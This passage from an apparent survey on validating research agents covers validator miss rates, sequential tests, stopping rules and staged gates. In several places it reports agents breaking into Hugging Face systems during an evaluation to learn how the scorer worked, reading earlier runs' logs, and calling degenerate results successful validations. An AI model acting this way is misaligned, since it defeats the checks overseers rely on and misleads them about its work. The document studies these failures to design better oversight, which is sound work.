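In every run, the agent found a large improvement at the start. Under self-report, it then gradually made the page worse with sensible-sounding additions, such as customer testimonials. The judge stopped some of these, but it accepted four of the ten changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. It approved one new banner with a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page was larger.

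Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where it could tell from the files whether a change had succeeded, because the page only had to meet five written requirements, such as containing an email field. The judge made no mistakes. Self-report remained useless, since half of the changes accepted on that basis achieved nothing. This is fairly good evidence that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information, and that more intelligence alone would not have helped.

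It is much weaker evidence for how well outside measurement works. Its zero in the table is true by definition, because the same number was used both to decide whether to accept a change and to measure whether the change had helped. The simulator also gave immediate, noise-free results, unlike real users. The judge had no access to the weights the simulator gave each feature, and it would have looked better if Park and Choi had chosen weights that rewarded testimonials.

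The test was also small, with one agent model and three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi changed their main measure after registering it. The original measure counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators would have scored zero on it. Park and Choi disclose this and report both versions.

In one case the judge may even have been right. The agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, which many companies would also consider a bad trade. The number of sign-ups is a proxy for what the company wants, and measuring it directly doesn't show when the two diverge.

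### Runs that could read each other's logs

Researchers often repeat a run to see whether the agent reaches the same result, but this is useful only if the later runs can't draw on the earlier ones. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, ran into this problem when it built an agent called Albert. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how Albert has to discover the invented laws of nature in simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, old logs and shared folders were sometimes visible, and some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing new experiments.

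When agents can read logs from earlier runs, Rowstron and Chadha write, "independent runs are no longer independent." If three runs report the same law but two of them read the first one's log, the law has been discovered only once. A mistake in the first run could be copied in the same way and would look just as well confirmed. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence for anyone working on the problem. They now isolate the runs, though in one set of later experiments they deliberately let agents pass on general strategies, with a filter that removes exact values.

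The models that grade the theories also come from the same two families as the agents' models, Gemini and GPT. The two graders have agreed so far, which would be weak reassurance if they shared blind spots. But comparing a theory with a known list of rules is easier than judging a research paper, and people have checked many of the grades.

The scoring program needs at least as much protection as the logs. According to METR's August 2026 report, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

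To test such protection, Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks, with a secret string on the simulator's side. Before each run, they confirmed that the agent's container could not fetch the string even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every change. This test covers network and file access, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out every other route.

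### Testing the validator

A gate can be faulty like any other program, so someone should test it before relying on it. Two error rates matter. The miss rate is the share of false results that the gate passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound results that it rejects. Measuring them requires cases with a known answer:

- Known-good cases, such as a result that several groups have replicated.
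- Known-bad cases, such as a withdrawn result, or a change of random seed submitted as an improvement.
- Planted errors, such as the flaws that Luo and colleagues added to research projects by hand.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody tests a gate first. In tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers, the gate was a language model that checked each change an agent wanted to make to the customer database. In the strictest version, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected change before the gate blocked it and ended the conversation.

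Im compared this version with no gates, using two agent models in both settings and two measures of success. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was for one model in the retail setting, where the gates turned 17 good outcomes into bad ones and four bad ones into good ones, although this could be chance (p = 0.24 after correction).

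Im read the records of two failed conversations and found that the gate lacked evidence it needed. To save space, it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the customer's order status came at character 950, so the gate rejected a valid request five times for lack of proof. In the other, the gate's summary had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Im didn't measure how much of the overall pattern this defect explains. Testing the gate on a few known-good requests with long order records would have exposed the defect before the experiment began.

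Checking a validator for consistency can't replace such a test. Im also had an LLM judge grade all 2,160 conversations twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which uses the correct final state of the database, only 56.2 percent of the time.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, and 55 were fully correct. The table shows how several validators did on these cases.

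| Validator | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 | Correct conversations rejected, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the company's policy in its instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct conversations, so either column alone would be misleading.

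The fixed rule only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. Im used the same comparison to define a forbidden change, so the rule could hardly miss one and looks like the best validator here. The two people found 53 conversations in which the agent made some kind of wrong decision about changing data, and the rule missed 29 of them. Most involved a change the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

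Eleven cases are also too few to establish a low miss rate. A validator that catches all 11 could still miss up to 24 percent of such errors, at 95 percent confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show that its miss rate is below 5 percent.

If a loop uses two validators, a researcher should run both on the same planted errors and count how many both miss. Their overall agreement rate is much less informative, because two independent validators that are each right 90 percent of the time will still agree on 82 percent of cases.

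### Miss rate or formal separation?

The fixed rule missed none of one kind of error and over half of a broader group. This suggests testing whether a validator is independent enough by counting how many of the errors that the loop it checks tends to produce get past it. Using a different company, model or building matters only if it lowers that number.

Let $w_j$ be the share of the loop's false results that are of type $j$, and $m_j$ the validator's miss rate for that type. The overall miss rate is then

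$$M = \sum_j w_j m_j.$$

Suppose that 95 percent of a loop's false results are lucky draws and 5 percent exploit a bug in the scoring program. A validator that misses 1 percent of the lucky draws and 80 percent of the exploits has an overall miss rate of about 5 percent. But if the agent sees the verdicts and builds on whatever passes, exploits will make up a growing share of the false results. Once they reach half, the same validator's miss rate is about 40 percent. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models that check the output of other models, also acknowledges that a real verifier's blind spots shift with the errors of the model it checks.

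The planted errors should therefore resemble those the loop currently produces, and the best source of them is the loop itself. Experts can examine a random sample of the results that the validator passed and add any false ones they find to its next test. The validator should also be tested again when the agent model changes, because a new model may make different mistakes.

People who prefer strict separation object that nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of, whereas a check that uses a different method may still expose one. They add that the team that wants the result may choose the planted errors and can make them easy to catch. And where mistakes can kill people, the tolerable miss rate may be too low to measure. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show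 that two validators jointly miss fewer than one error in a million, a researcher would have to test them on about three million errors without a joint miss.

This last argument also counts against relying on separation. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, and that it isn't safe to assume they do. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart and still made the same mistakes. Separation can also do harm if it cuts the validator off from the evidence, as it did for the judge that couldn't see the sign-ups.

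A miss rate is meaningful only if the validator has some separation from the agent. The agent must not be able to edit the scorer or the records, or see the test cases, and someone without a stake in the result should choose the planted errors. Once these conditions are met, the measured miss rate is a better guide than further separation for most research. Where an unforeseen error would be very damaging, it makes sense to add a different validation method or an outside group, even if tests with planted errors show no benefit.

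An experiment could test whether this is right. Researchers would collect finished results from many loops and have several validators with different degrees of separation judge the same results. For language-model validators, they could use the categories in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025): the model that produced the result, another from the same family, and one from a different family. They would add a check by a different method and one by an outside group. Before any validator judged the results, they would measure its miss rate on planted errors. Finally, independent replication would establish which results were false.

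If miss rates on planted errors predict misses on real ones, formal separation adds little. If closely related validators do well on planted errors but miss many more real ones than separate validators, the advocates of strict separation are right. About 200 false results would be enough to distinguish a 10 percent miss rate from a 20 percent one in most such comparisons. Replication would be the expensive part, because finding 200 false results means replicating about 800 if a quarter of them are false.

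## When should an iterative agent stop searching?

Even with a well-tested validator, someone still has to decide when the search should end. An agent that stops too soon misses better results. An agent that never stops wastes money and gets more chances to find a lucky score. There are three good reasons to stop, and each depends on different information:

- The evidence already establishes the claim. This depends on how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.
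- Further search is not worth its cost. This depends on how much another trial is likely to add.
- The proxy no longer tracks the goal. This depends on some measurement other than the proxy.

Suppose an agent has made a program 12 percent faster in 40 trials. Repeated timings may show that the gain is real, with promising ideas still to try. The gain may instead be uncertain, but finding out whether it is real would take more work than the answer is worth. If the benchmark no longer resembles real use, neither the gain nor the remaining ideas matter much. A rule such as "stop after 100 trials" roughly limits the work but ignores the evidence for the gain, the remaining ideas and the benchmark's relevance.

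### How current systems decide

Research agents mostly stop for practical reasons:

- A fixed length. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, run Station, an environment in which several agents pursue their own research directions, for exactly 300 time steps.
- A budget. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, limit both time and spending on model use. The agents can check the time left but not the money spent. At the spending limit, the system aborts the run and saves the files as they are.
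- An empty plan. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe Deep Research, a system used mainly for biology. In autonomous mode, it runs until its planning agent proposes no next step, or for 20 rounds by default.
- The model's own judgement. In SelfAI, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAI*, tested on 12 tasks, a language model reads the record of past trials and decides whether more are worthwhile.
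- A plateau. *MAGNET* stops once several versions in a row have each raised the score by less than a set amount.

Deep Research also has a semi-autonomous mode with a default limit of five rounds. A separate agent pauses the run and asks the user for guidance if, for example, two findings contradict each other or the next steps lead in incompatible directions. These are sensible reasons to pause, but Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the part of the system that analyses data. Their results therefore don't show whether an empty plan means that the question is answered or that the planner failed to generate another useful step.

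None of these rules controls the chance of announcing a false result. Statisticians have worked on that problem since the 1940s, and their methods suit an agent well.

### When the evidence is strong enough

Suppose an agent compares a new method with an old one, adds data in batches and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the two methods are equally good, every look at the data has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and the agent needs only one. The looks overlap, because each includes all the earlier data, so the risks don't simply add up. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the totals in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969):

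| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) extends this to 100 looks in a simulated comparison of two groups of pupils and finds a false positive rate of 37.6 percent. With more looks the rate approaches 100 percent, because a researcher with unlimited data who waits for a p-value below 0.05 will always get one eventually (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015).

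If the number of times an agent will check its results is fixed in advance, a stricter significance threshold at each check can control the overall false positive rate. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall rate at 5 percent. Clinical trials use a similar method. An agent that can check its results at any time needs a more flexible one.

Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945. It tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data so far if the improvement is real, divided by their probability if there is none. The test stops and accepts the improvement if the ratio reaches an upper boundary $A$, stops and rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary $B$, and otherwise takes another observation.

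The boundaries follow from the error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of accepting an improvement that doesn't exist and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting a real one. Any series of observations that ends at the upper boundary is at least $A$ times as likely with a real improvement as without one, so $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\beta)/A$. The same reasoning at the lower boundary shows that $\beta$ is at most $B(1-\alpha)$. For error rates of 5 and 10 percent, Wald therefore sets

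$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.105.$$

Suppose an agent compares two versions of a program on cases where exactly one succeeds. The new version wins half of these cases if it is no better and 70 percent if the improvement is real. Each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$, and each loss multiplies it by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Nine wins in a row take the ratio past 18, and five losses in a row take it below 0.105. On average, the test needs about 30 cases if the improvement is real and about 25 if there is none. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 50.

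The test's weakness is that the researcher has to specify the size of the improvement. If the new version's true win rate is 60 percent, the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 40 cases on average and is almost equally likely to reach either conclusion.

E-values relax this requirement. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (no effect) is true. It can be understood as the amount a researcher holds after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if there is no effect. If the researcher bets the whole amount again on each new experiment, the total is the product of the e-values. With no effect, the average total still can't exceed one dollar, whenever the researcher stops, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A researcher working at the 5 percent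 level may therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20, without planning the number of looks in advance.

Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value. The threshold here is 20 instead of 18 because the guarantee doesn't depend on giving up at a lower boundary. In a simulation from *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021), a standard test for comparing two success rates produced more and more false positives as the data were checked repeatedly, while the error rate of the e-value tests stayed bounded.

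However, the e-value method takes longer to detect a real effect. In the pupil simulation with a real effect, it detected the effect in 21 percent of the studies by 200 pupils per group, in 48 percent by 400 and in 92 percent by 1,000.

### POPPER and its assumptions

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built e-values into an agent called POPPER. It takes a hypothesis in plain language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", and works in rounds:

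1. One agent proposes an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis, which is that the gene has no such role.
2. An LLM judge checks that the experiment is relevant.
3. Another agent carries out the experiment, in their tests by analysing existing data, and reports a p-value.
4. A formula turns the p-value into an e-value, and the system multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. The run ends when the product reaches $1/\alpha$ or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

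The formula is $e = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, every p-value is equally likely, so $e$ averages exactly 1. The published example is consistent with $\kappa = 0.5$, which gives $e = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A result at $p = 0.05$ then gives an $e$ of about 2.2, so the agent needs four such results in a row to pass 20. A single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to do so alone.

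In the ZAP70 example, the first experiment found nothing ($p = 1$), so the evidence fell to 0.5. The second, on whether ZAP70 and genes of the Interleukin-2 pathway are active in the same tissues, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth looked at rare mutations, had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78. (The arithmetic works only if the failed third experiment also halved the evidence, which is a cautious way to treat it.)

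Huang and colleagues report that POPPER kept false positives under control across six fields. In a comparison with nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, it performed about as well and took a tenth of the time.

The error guarantee holds only if, when the gene has no role, every null hypothesis the agent tests is also true. The tissue experiment in the example probably fails this condition. Both ZAP70 and the Interleukin-2 pathway are active in immune cells, so tissues with many immune cells would show both even if neither affected the other. Without that experiment, the evidence comes to about 5.8, well short of 20. The biological claim may still be right, but the guarantee in this run depends on a language model's judgment of which experiments are relevant.

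The proof also assumes that the data played no part in training the agents. The example uses well-known public databases, and a language model may have been trained on papers that describe their contents. It could then choose experiments whose successful results were in its training data.

All these tests apply to a claim that stays the same while evidence accumulates. If an agent changes its candidate partway through, the test has to start again at 1 for the new candidate. Each test also covers only one claim, so an agent that tests many changes needs a shared error budget like the one in REUSE.

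### When another trial costs more than it brings

An agent with a well-supported result may still profit from looking for a better one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simple version of this problem. A searcher can pay to open boxes with unknown payoffs and keeps the best payoff found. Each box has a reservation value $z$, the payoff in hand at which opening the box is exactly worth its cost $c$:

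$$c = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - z,\, 0)\big],$$

where $X$ is the unknown payoff. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation value first and stop when the best payoff so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose each trial costs 0.02 and has a payoff that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected improvement over a best result of $z$ is $(1-z)^2/2$. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives $z = 0.8$, so the agent should stop once its best result reaches 0.8. Each trial has a 20 percent chance of reaching that threshold, so the search takes five trials on average and ends with an average payoff of 0.9, or 0.80 after costs. The best fixed number of trials, six, would leave only 0.74 on average, because the agent would continue after an early success and stop after six poor results.

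The rule can favour ideas that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose each idea costs 0.02 to try. A safe idea that is certain to yield 0.6 has a reservation value of 0.58, while a risky one that yields 1 with a probability of 10 percent, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of 0.8. The agent should therefore try the risky idea first, since it can still use the safe one if the risky one fails.

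This requires the agent to know the distribution of payoffs, which a research agent seldom does. Suppose it assumes a maximum payoff of 1 when the true maximum is 0.7. It will search forever for a payoff of 0.8, although it should have stopped at about 0.53. If the true maximum is 2, it will stop at 0.8 when it should have kept searching until it reached about 1.7.

An agent can learn the distribution as it searches, but then a simple threshold may no longer work. Rothschild made this point about shoppers in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974). For example, a line of research might be either barren, with every trial scoring 0.3, or rich, with half the trials scoring 0.5 and half scoring 1. An agent that gets 0.3 should stop because it now knows that the line is barren, but one that gets 0.5 should continue because the higher score shows that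 the line is rich and another trial could score 1.

An agent's recent failures are a rough guide to when it should stop. If 50 trials in a row have brought no improvement, and every trial has the same independent chance of success, that chance is below 5.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 10 dollars per trial, the next one is worth running only if an improvement would be worth at least 172 dollars.

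But a new idea can make further search worthwhile, even after many failed experiments. *MAGNET* describes how its loop tried to replace handwritten rules for recognizing unsafe videos. More than 690 experiments with one type of neural network did no better than 0.929 on the main accuracy measure, while the handwritten rules scored 0.950. The system then kept the existing video analysis and learned only the final decision, and about 100 configurations were enough to reach 0.965. It would have been right to stop the neural network experiments much earlier, but wrong to stop the project. An agent should therefore estimate the value of each line of research separately.

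Two more assumptions usually fail in a research loop. Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher sees the true payoff, but an agent sees only a noisy score. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate (the winner's curse), so it tends to cross the stopping threshold too soon. The rule also requires the payoff and the cost to be in the same unit. EurekAgent set a record for packing 26 circles into a square by raising the best known sum of the radii from 2.635986 to 2.635999, for less than $11. A formula can't determine whether that improvement was worth the cost until someone assigns it a dollar value.

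### When the score and the goal part ways

A falling score is an obvious reason to stop, but it is more dangerous when the score keeps rising while the result gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and then optimized a language model's answers against a small model's ratings. The small model's ratings kept improving, but the large model's ratings of the same answers rose at first and then fell.

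Let $d$ measure how far the optimization has moved the language model from its starting point (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the optimization consisted of generating $n$ answers and picking the best, the true quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Both constants come from comparing the proxy with the large model's ratings, so nobody can find the peak from the proxy alone.

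*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that guarantees a learner stops before its performance on the true goal declines. The paper represents each strategy as a point defined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true goal are directions in this space, and the researcher must know that the angle between them is at most $\theta$. At first the learner moves almost exactly in the proxy's direction. As it reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and the angle $\varphi$ between its movement and the proxy grows. As long as $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90 degrees, every step also improves performance on the true goal. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the learner can safely continue until $\varphi$ reaches 60.

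This guarantee covers the worst case, so the rule may stop while the true goal is still improving. It also needs a limit on $\theta$ from a source other than the proxy. Someone must be able to calculate the directions, which requires a small enough problem, and an agent that rewrites code has no such geometry.

Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, extended this work to systems that generate many answers and pick among them by score. They proved that, for a broad class of such methods, performance on the true goal inherently rises and then declines as selection increases. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best amount of selection, but it too needs information about the true goal.

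For research agents, the evidence is more anecdotal. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked an agent to improve the fire predictions of a global vegetation model. The model predicted too much fire in regions where little burns, so lowering its predictions could raise the overall score while ruining them for forests that do burn. In one run, the agent's highest-scoring candidate scored 0.6774 overall and a gentler version 0.6767, a difference within the noise. But the highest-scoring candidate lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, and the gentler one by only 0.004. A separate language model, given the regional results, rejected the higher-scoring candidate.

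By contrast, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that test results kept improving with the search score in long Kaggle searches. Test results don't inevitably decline within a realistic budget, which is a reason to measure whether they do.

The optimized score alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. It can keep rising while it diverges from the goal, so a rule based only on the score continues the search when it should end. A plateau isn't informative either, because luck alone can produce one. When all candidates are equally good, the best observed score still rises by chance as trials accumulate, but more and more slowly. The curve therefore flattens as if the agent had found all the real improvements, although it has found none.

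The video classifier in *MAGNET* shows that the last gains before a plateau can mean very little. Between the seventh and eighth versions, the score rose from 0.9849 to 0.9851. The eighth version missed one fewer unsafe video but flagged two more safe ones, so its total errors rose from 11 to 12. The ninth version scored the same as the eighth, and the company declared a "hard ceiling". This was probably the right decision about cost, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier improvement would carry over to new videos. The company also tested the classifier by leaving out one type of video at a time and found no loss, but those videos came from the same 592 that had guided all nine versions.

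A better signal comes from a second set of cases, scored by a program outside the loop. Every 50 trials, for example, the program might compare the current version with the last one checked and return only whether the agent should continue. The search should stop if the search score has risen over the last few checks but the second score hasn't. A single bad check is weak evidence because the second set's scores are noisy too. Since the second set influences which version becomes final, the researcher needs a third, sealed set for the reported result.

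### Agents that stop too early

Srinivasan and Paragiri also report two cases in which an outside program kept an agent from stopping too soon. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work or fell idle, the program sent a summary of the evidence to a judge that ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the agent. If the work didn't meet the written requirements, the program prompted the agent to continue.

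In one run, the agent had a result that looked finished, and the program made it try combinations of changes that it had skipped. The final answer was still to keep the original model. In another run, the agent tried to stop with a candidate whose score differed from the original's by no more than noise, and the program again made it continue. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that an instruction at the start of the run couldn't have done the same, because a prompt can't restart an agent that has already finished.

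The paper presents one cleanly certified run as its clearest evidence and doesn't measure how often the program changes an outcome. The extra search gave the first run's conclusion better support but didn't produce a better model. Refusing to let an agent stop until its score clearly beats the original would also bring back the problem of repeated looks, since every refusal gives the agent another chance to beat it by luck. The program avoided this in the first run by accepting "no improvement" as an answer.

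Leaving one line of research for an easier one is a milder form of stopping early. In Station, a supervising agent makes the others commit to a research direction for a minimum period and lets them leave it only for exceptional reasons, such as a missing software package. Every 50 steps, the agents must also reflect on whether their direction is worthwhile. Du and Chung gave the agents the central question of a published paper and measured what share of its findings the agents rediscovered. On one task, the agents rediscovered 75.8 percent with both mechanisms and 57.9 percent without them. Du and Chung removed both at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commitment.

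Agents also stop because they wrongly conclude that they have succeeded. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning idea from conception to a paper, three of which failed. The agents described degenerate results, such as an error of exactly zero or a placeholder reward signal, as "successful hypothesis validation". In one case, the agents went on to test their hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95 percent below its published level. These observations come from a handful of runs with 2025 models, so they show that agents can badly misjudge whether they have succeeded, but not how often this happens.

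### Agents that stop too late

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) measured agents' judgments of their evidence separately from their actions. Seven agents answered questions that required two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs, the researchers replaced the search results with unrelated paragraphs. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question couldn't affect the real run.

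When the tool had failed, the agents whose judgements were recorded called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but they kept using it. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered no more than 7 percent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The basic instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions, so the agents may have seen no penalty for continuing. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the agents about the limit and added that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The three smallest models then gave most of their answers on the last action. When the limit was 16, they waited for the sixteenth action, used about twice as many searches and did no better. These results make EurekAgent's decision to hide its spending limit from the agents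 look wiser, although Xin and colleagues did not compare hidden and visible limits.

Stating a stopping rule in the instructions helped only partly. Enforcing a stop with a program worked better. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to answer. This raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five of the models, averaged over six conditions, including some in which the tool recovered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly stopped on the evidence unprompted. The program raised Sonnet's success with a broken tool from 40 to 51 percent, but Sonnet's overall gain of 2.2 points could have been chance (p = 0.051).

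The enforced rule wasn't always the best choice. One small Qwen model scored 0.237 with the rule alone and 0.328 when it was only told its limit, because it often answered too early if it wasn't told. With both, it scored 0.375. The tool in these experiments also recovered after at most three failures or not at all, so a limit of five suited it well. In tests with later recovery, the rule could end the attempts just before the tool started working. Answering a trivia question from memory is also very different from ending an experiment, where memory can't replace the missing data.

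*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested whether a more careful stopping rule works better than a fixed limit on rounds. One language model wrote an answer, another criticized it, and the writer revised it, for up to six rounds. To compare the rules on the same drafts, Shrivastava saved all six drafts for each of 60 questions and calculated where each rule would have stopped. The simpler rule stopped when the draft's meaning had hardly changed for two rounds. The full rule also had an LLM judge grade every draft and stopped when the grade failed to improve. The table compares both rules with always running six rounds, which had an average quality of 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

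| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full rule with quality judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-graded round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full rule stopped earlier than the low-compute one but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because grading used more tokens than writing. It did not improve quality. One likely reason is that the judge is noisy. If two drafts are equally good, it will grade the second no higher than the first about half the time, so the rule stops more or less at random. A rule that relied only on the critic's approval used all six rounds on average and saved nothing.

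Shrivastava concludes that stopping early is easy and that finding the best round is the open problem, since the best-graded round scored 0.115 higher than the last. But much of that gap may come from picking the highest of several noisy grades (a winner's curse). Among six equally good drafts, the highest grade will on average exceed the last draft's grade by about 1.27 standard deviations of the grading noise, so a standard deviation of about 0.09 would explain the whole gap. All the models were small, and the questions were so easy that revising the first draft did not help. A long proof or a data analysis might gain more from further rounds.

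Larger models don't reliably stop at better times. On a house-price prediction task, Wu and colleagues found that nearly all the models reached the same best result, but two with 70 billion parameters searched longer than necessary. On a mathematical task, some large models searched too widely and others stopped too soon. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Fixed rules or the agent's discretion?

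People who favour fixed rules can point to known error rates. An e-value threshold of 20 keeps its known error rate only if the agent can't lower it to 10 when a result looks promising. A fixed rule also takes few resources to apply and leaves a record that an outsider can check. Zhang and colleagues' agents judged the evidence well but then failed to act on it, which is a practical argument for fixed rules.

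People who favour discretion can argue that a stopping rule doesn't cover every situation. An agent may notice that the data are corrupt, or have an idea that makes the last 690 failures irrelevant. A rule tuned on one kind of task may also fail on another.

How much discretion an agent should have over stopping depends on the reason for stopping. It should have none in deciding whether a claim is established, because the guarantee depends on a threshold fixed before the search. Whether the proxy still works should be measured from outside the loop, since an agent that sees only the proxy cannot tell. Discretion is most useful for cost, because the agent often knows more than anyone else about which ideas remain. Even then, the agent should probably supply the judgement and a program should act on it, within a hard spending limit. To continue past the limit, the agent can request an extension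 and name the new idea. Someone outside the loop should decide, and the log should record the request.

The studies so far can't confirm this for research because the best-controlled ones use short question-answering tasks. A better test would use research tasks with known answers: some where no improvement is possible, some where a large improvement comes late, and some where the proxy gradually diverges from the goal. Researchers would run the same agents with four ways of deciding when to stop: the agents' own judgement, a rule in their instructions, a program that applies the rule to their judgements, and a program that uses an outside measurement. They would then compare true quality on held-out data, total cost and the share of false claims.

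Researchers could save long runs and replay the stopping rules on them, as Shrivastava did, which removes much of the noise. They would also need live runs, because an agent told its deadline behaves differently. If the difference in quality between two arrangements has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, about 126 tasks would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.05 four times out of five. Distinguishing false-claim rates of 5 and 15 percent would take about 140 tasks per arrangement on which no improvement is possible. If agents that decide when to stop outperform the enforced rule at the same average cost, on tasks for which nobody tuned the rule, they should have more freedom to do so. If they do better only by spending more, giving the enforced rule a larger budget would work as well.

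## How several gates work in sequence

No validator is both easy enough to run on every candidate and reliable enough to settle whether the best candidate's result is real, so research groups use several gates in sequence. They run the easy ones first and save the scarce ones, such as a sealed test or a week of an expert's time, for last.

### A thousand molecules and three gates

In a hypothetical project, an agent proposes 1,000 molecules, 50 of which block an enzyme. Each molecule has to pass a computer screen, an assay in the group's laboratory and a test by an outside laboratory. Each gate passes 90 percent of the blockers that reach it. The screen passes 20 percent of the non-blockers, and the assay and the outside test each pass 10 percent of those that reach them. The last two columns show the results if the assay shares the screen's errors and passes 60 percent of the non-blockers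 that reach it.

| | Real | False | Share real | False, shared errors | Share real, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% | 950 | 5% |
| After the screen | 45 | 190 | 19% | 190 | 19% |
| After the assay | 40.5 | 19 | 68% | 114 | 26% |
| After the outside test | 36.5 | 1.9 | 95% | 11.4 | 76% |

If the gates' errors are unrelated, about 36 real blockers and 2 false ones remain, so 95 percent of the survivors are real. If the gates share errors, that figure falls to about 76 percent with the same number of gates.

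If the screen costs $1 per molecule, the assay $20 and the outside test $500, the whole project costs about $35,000, with the outside laboratory testing about 60 molecules. In the opposite order, the same number of molecules would pass all three gates, but the outside laboratory would have to test all 1,000 and the project would cost about $503,000.

"Cheapest first" is only an approximation, because a cheap gate that rejects almost nothing can wait. Let $c$ be the cost of a test and $q$ the probability that it rejects a candidate. If test A comes directly before test B, the pair costs $c_A + (1-q_A)c_B$ on average, because B runs only when A doesn't reject. In the other order it costs $c_B + (1-q_B)c_A$. A should therefore go first if

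$$\frac{c_A}{q_A} < \frac{c_B}{q_B}.$$

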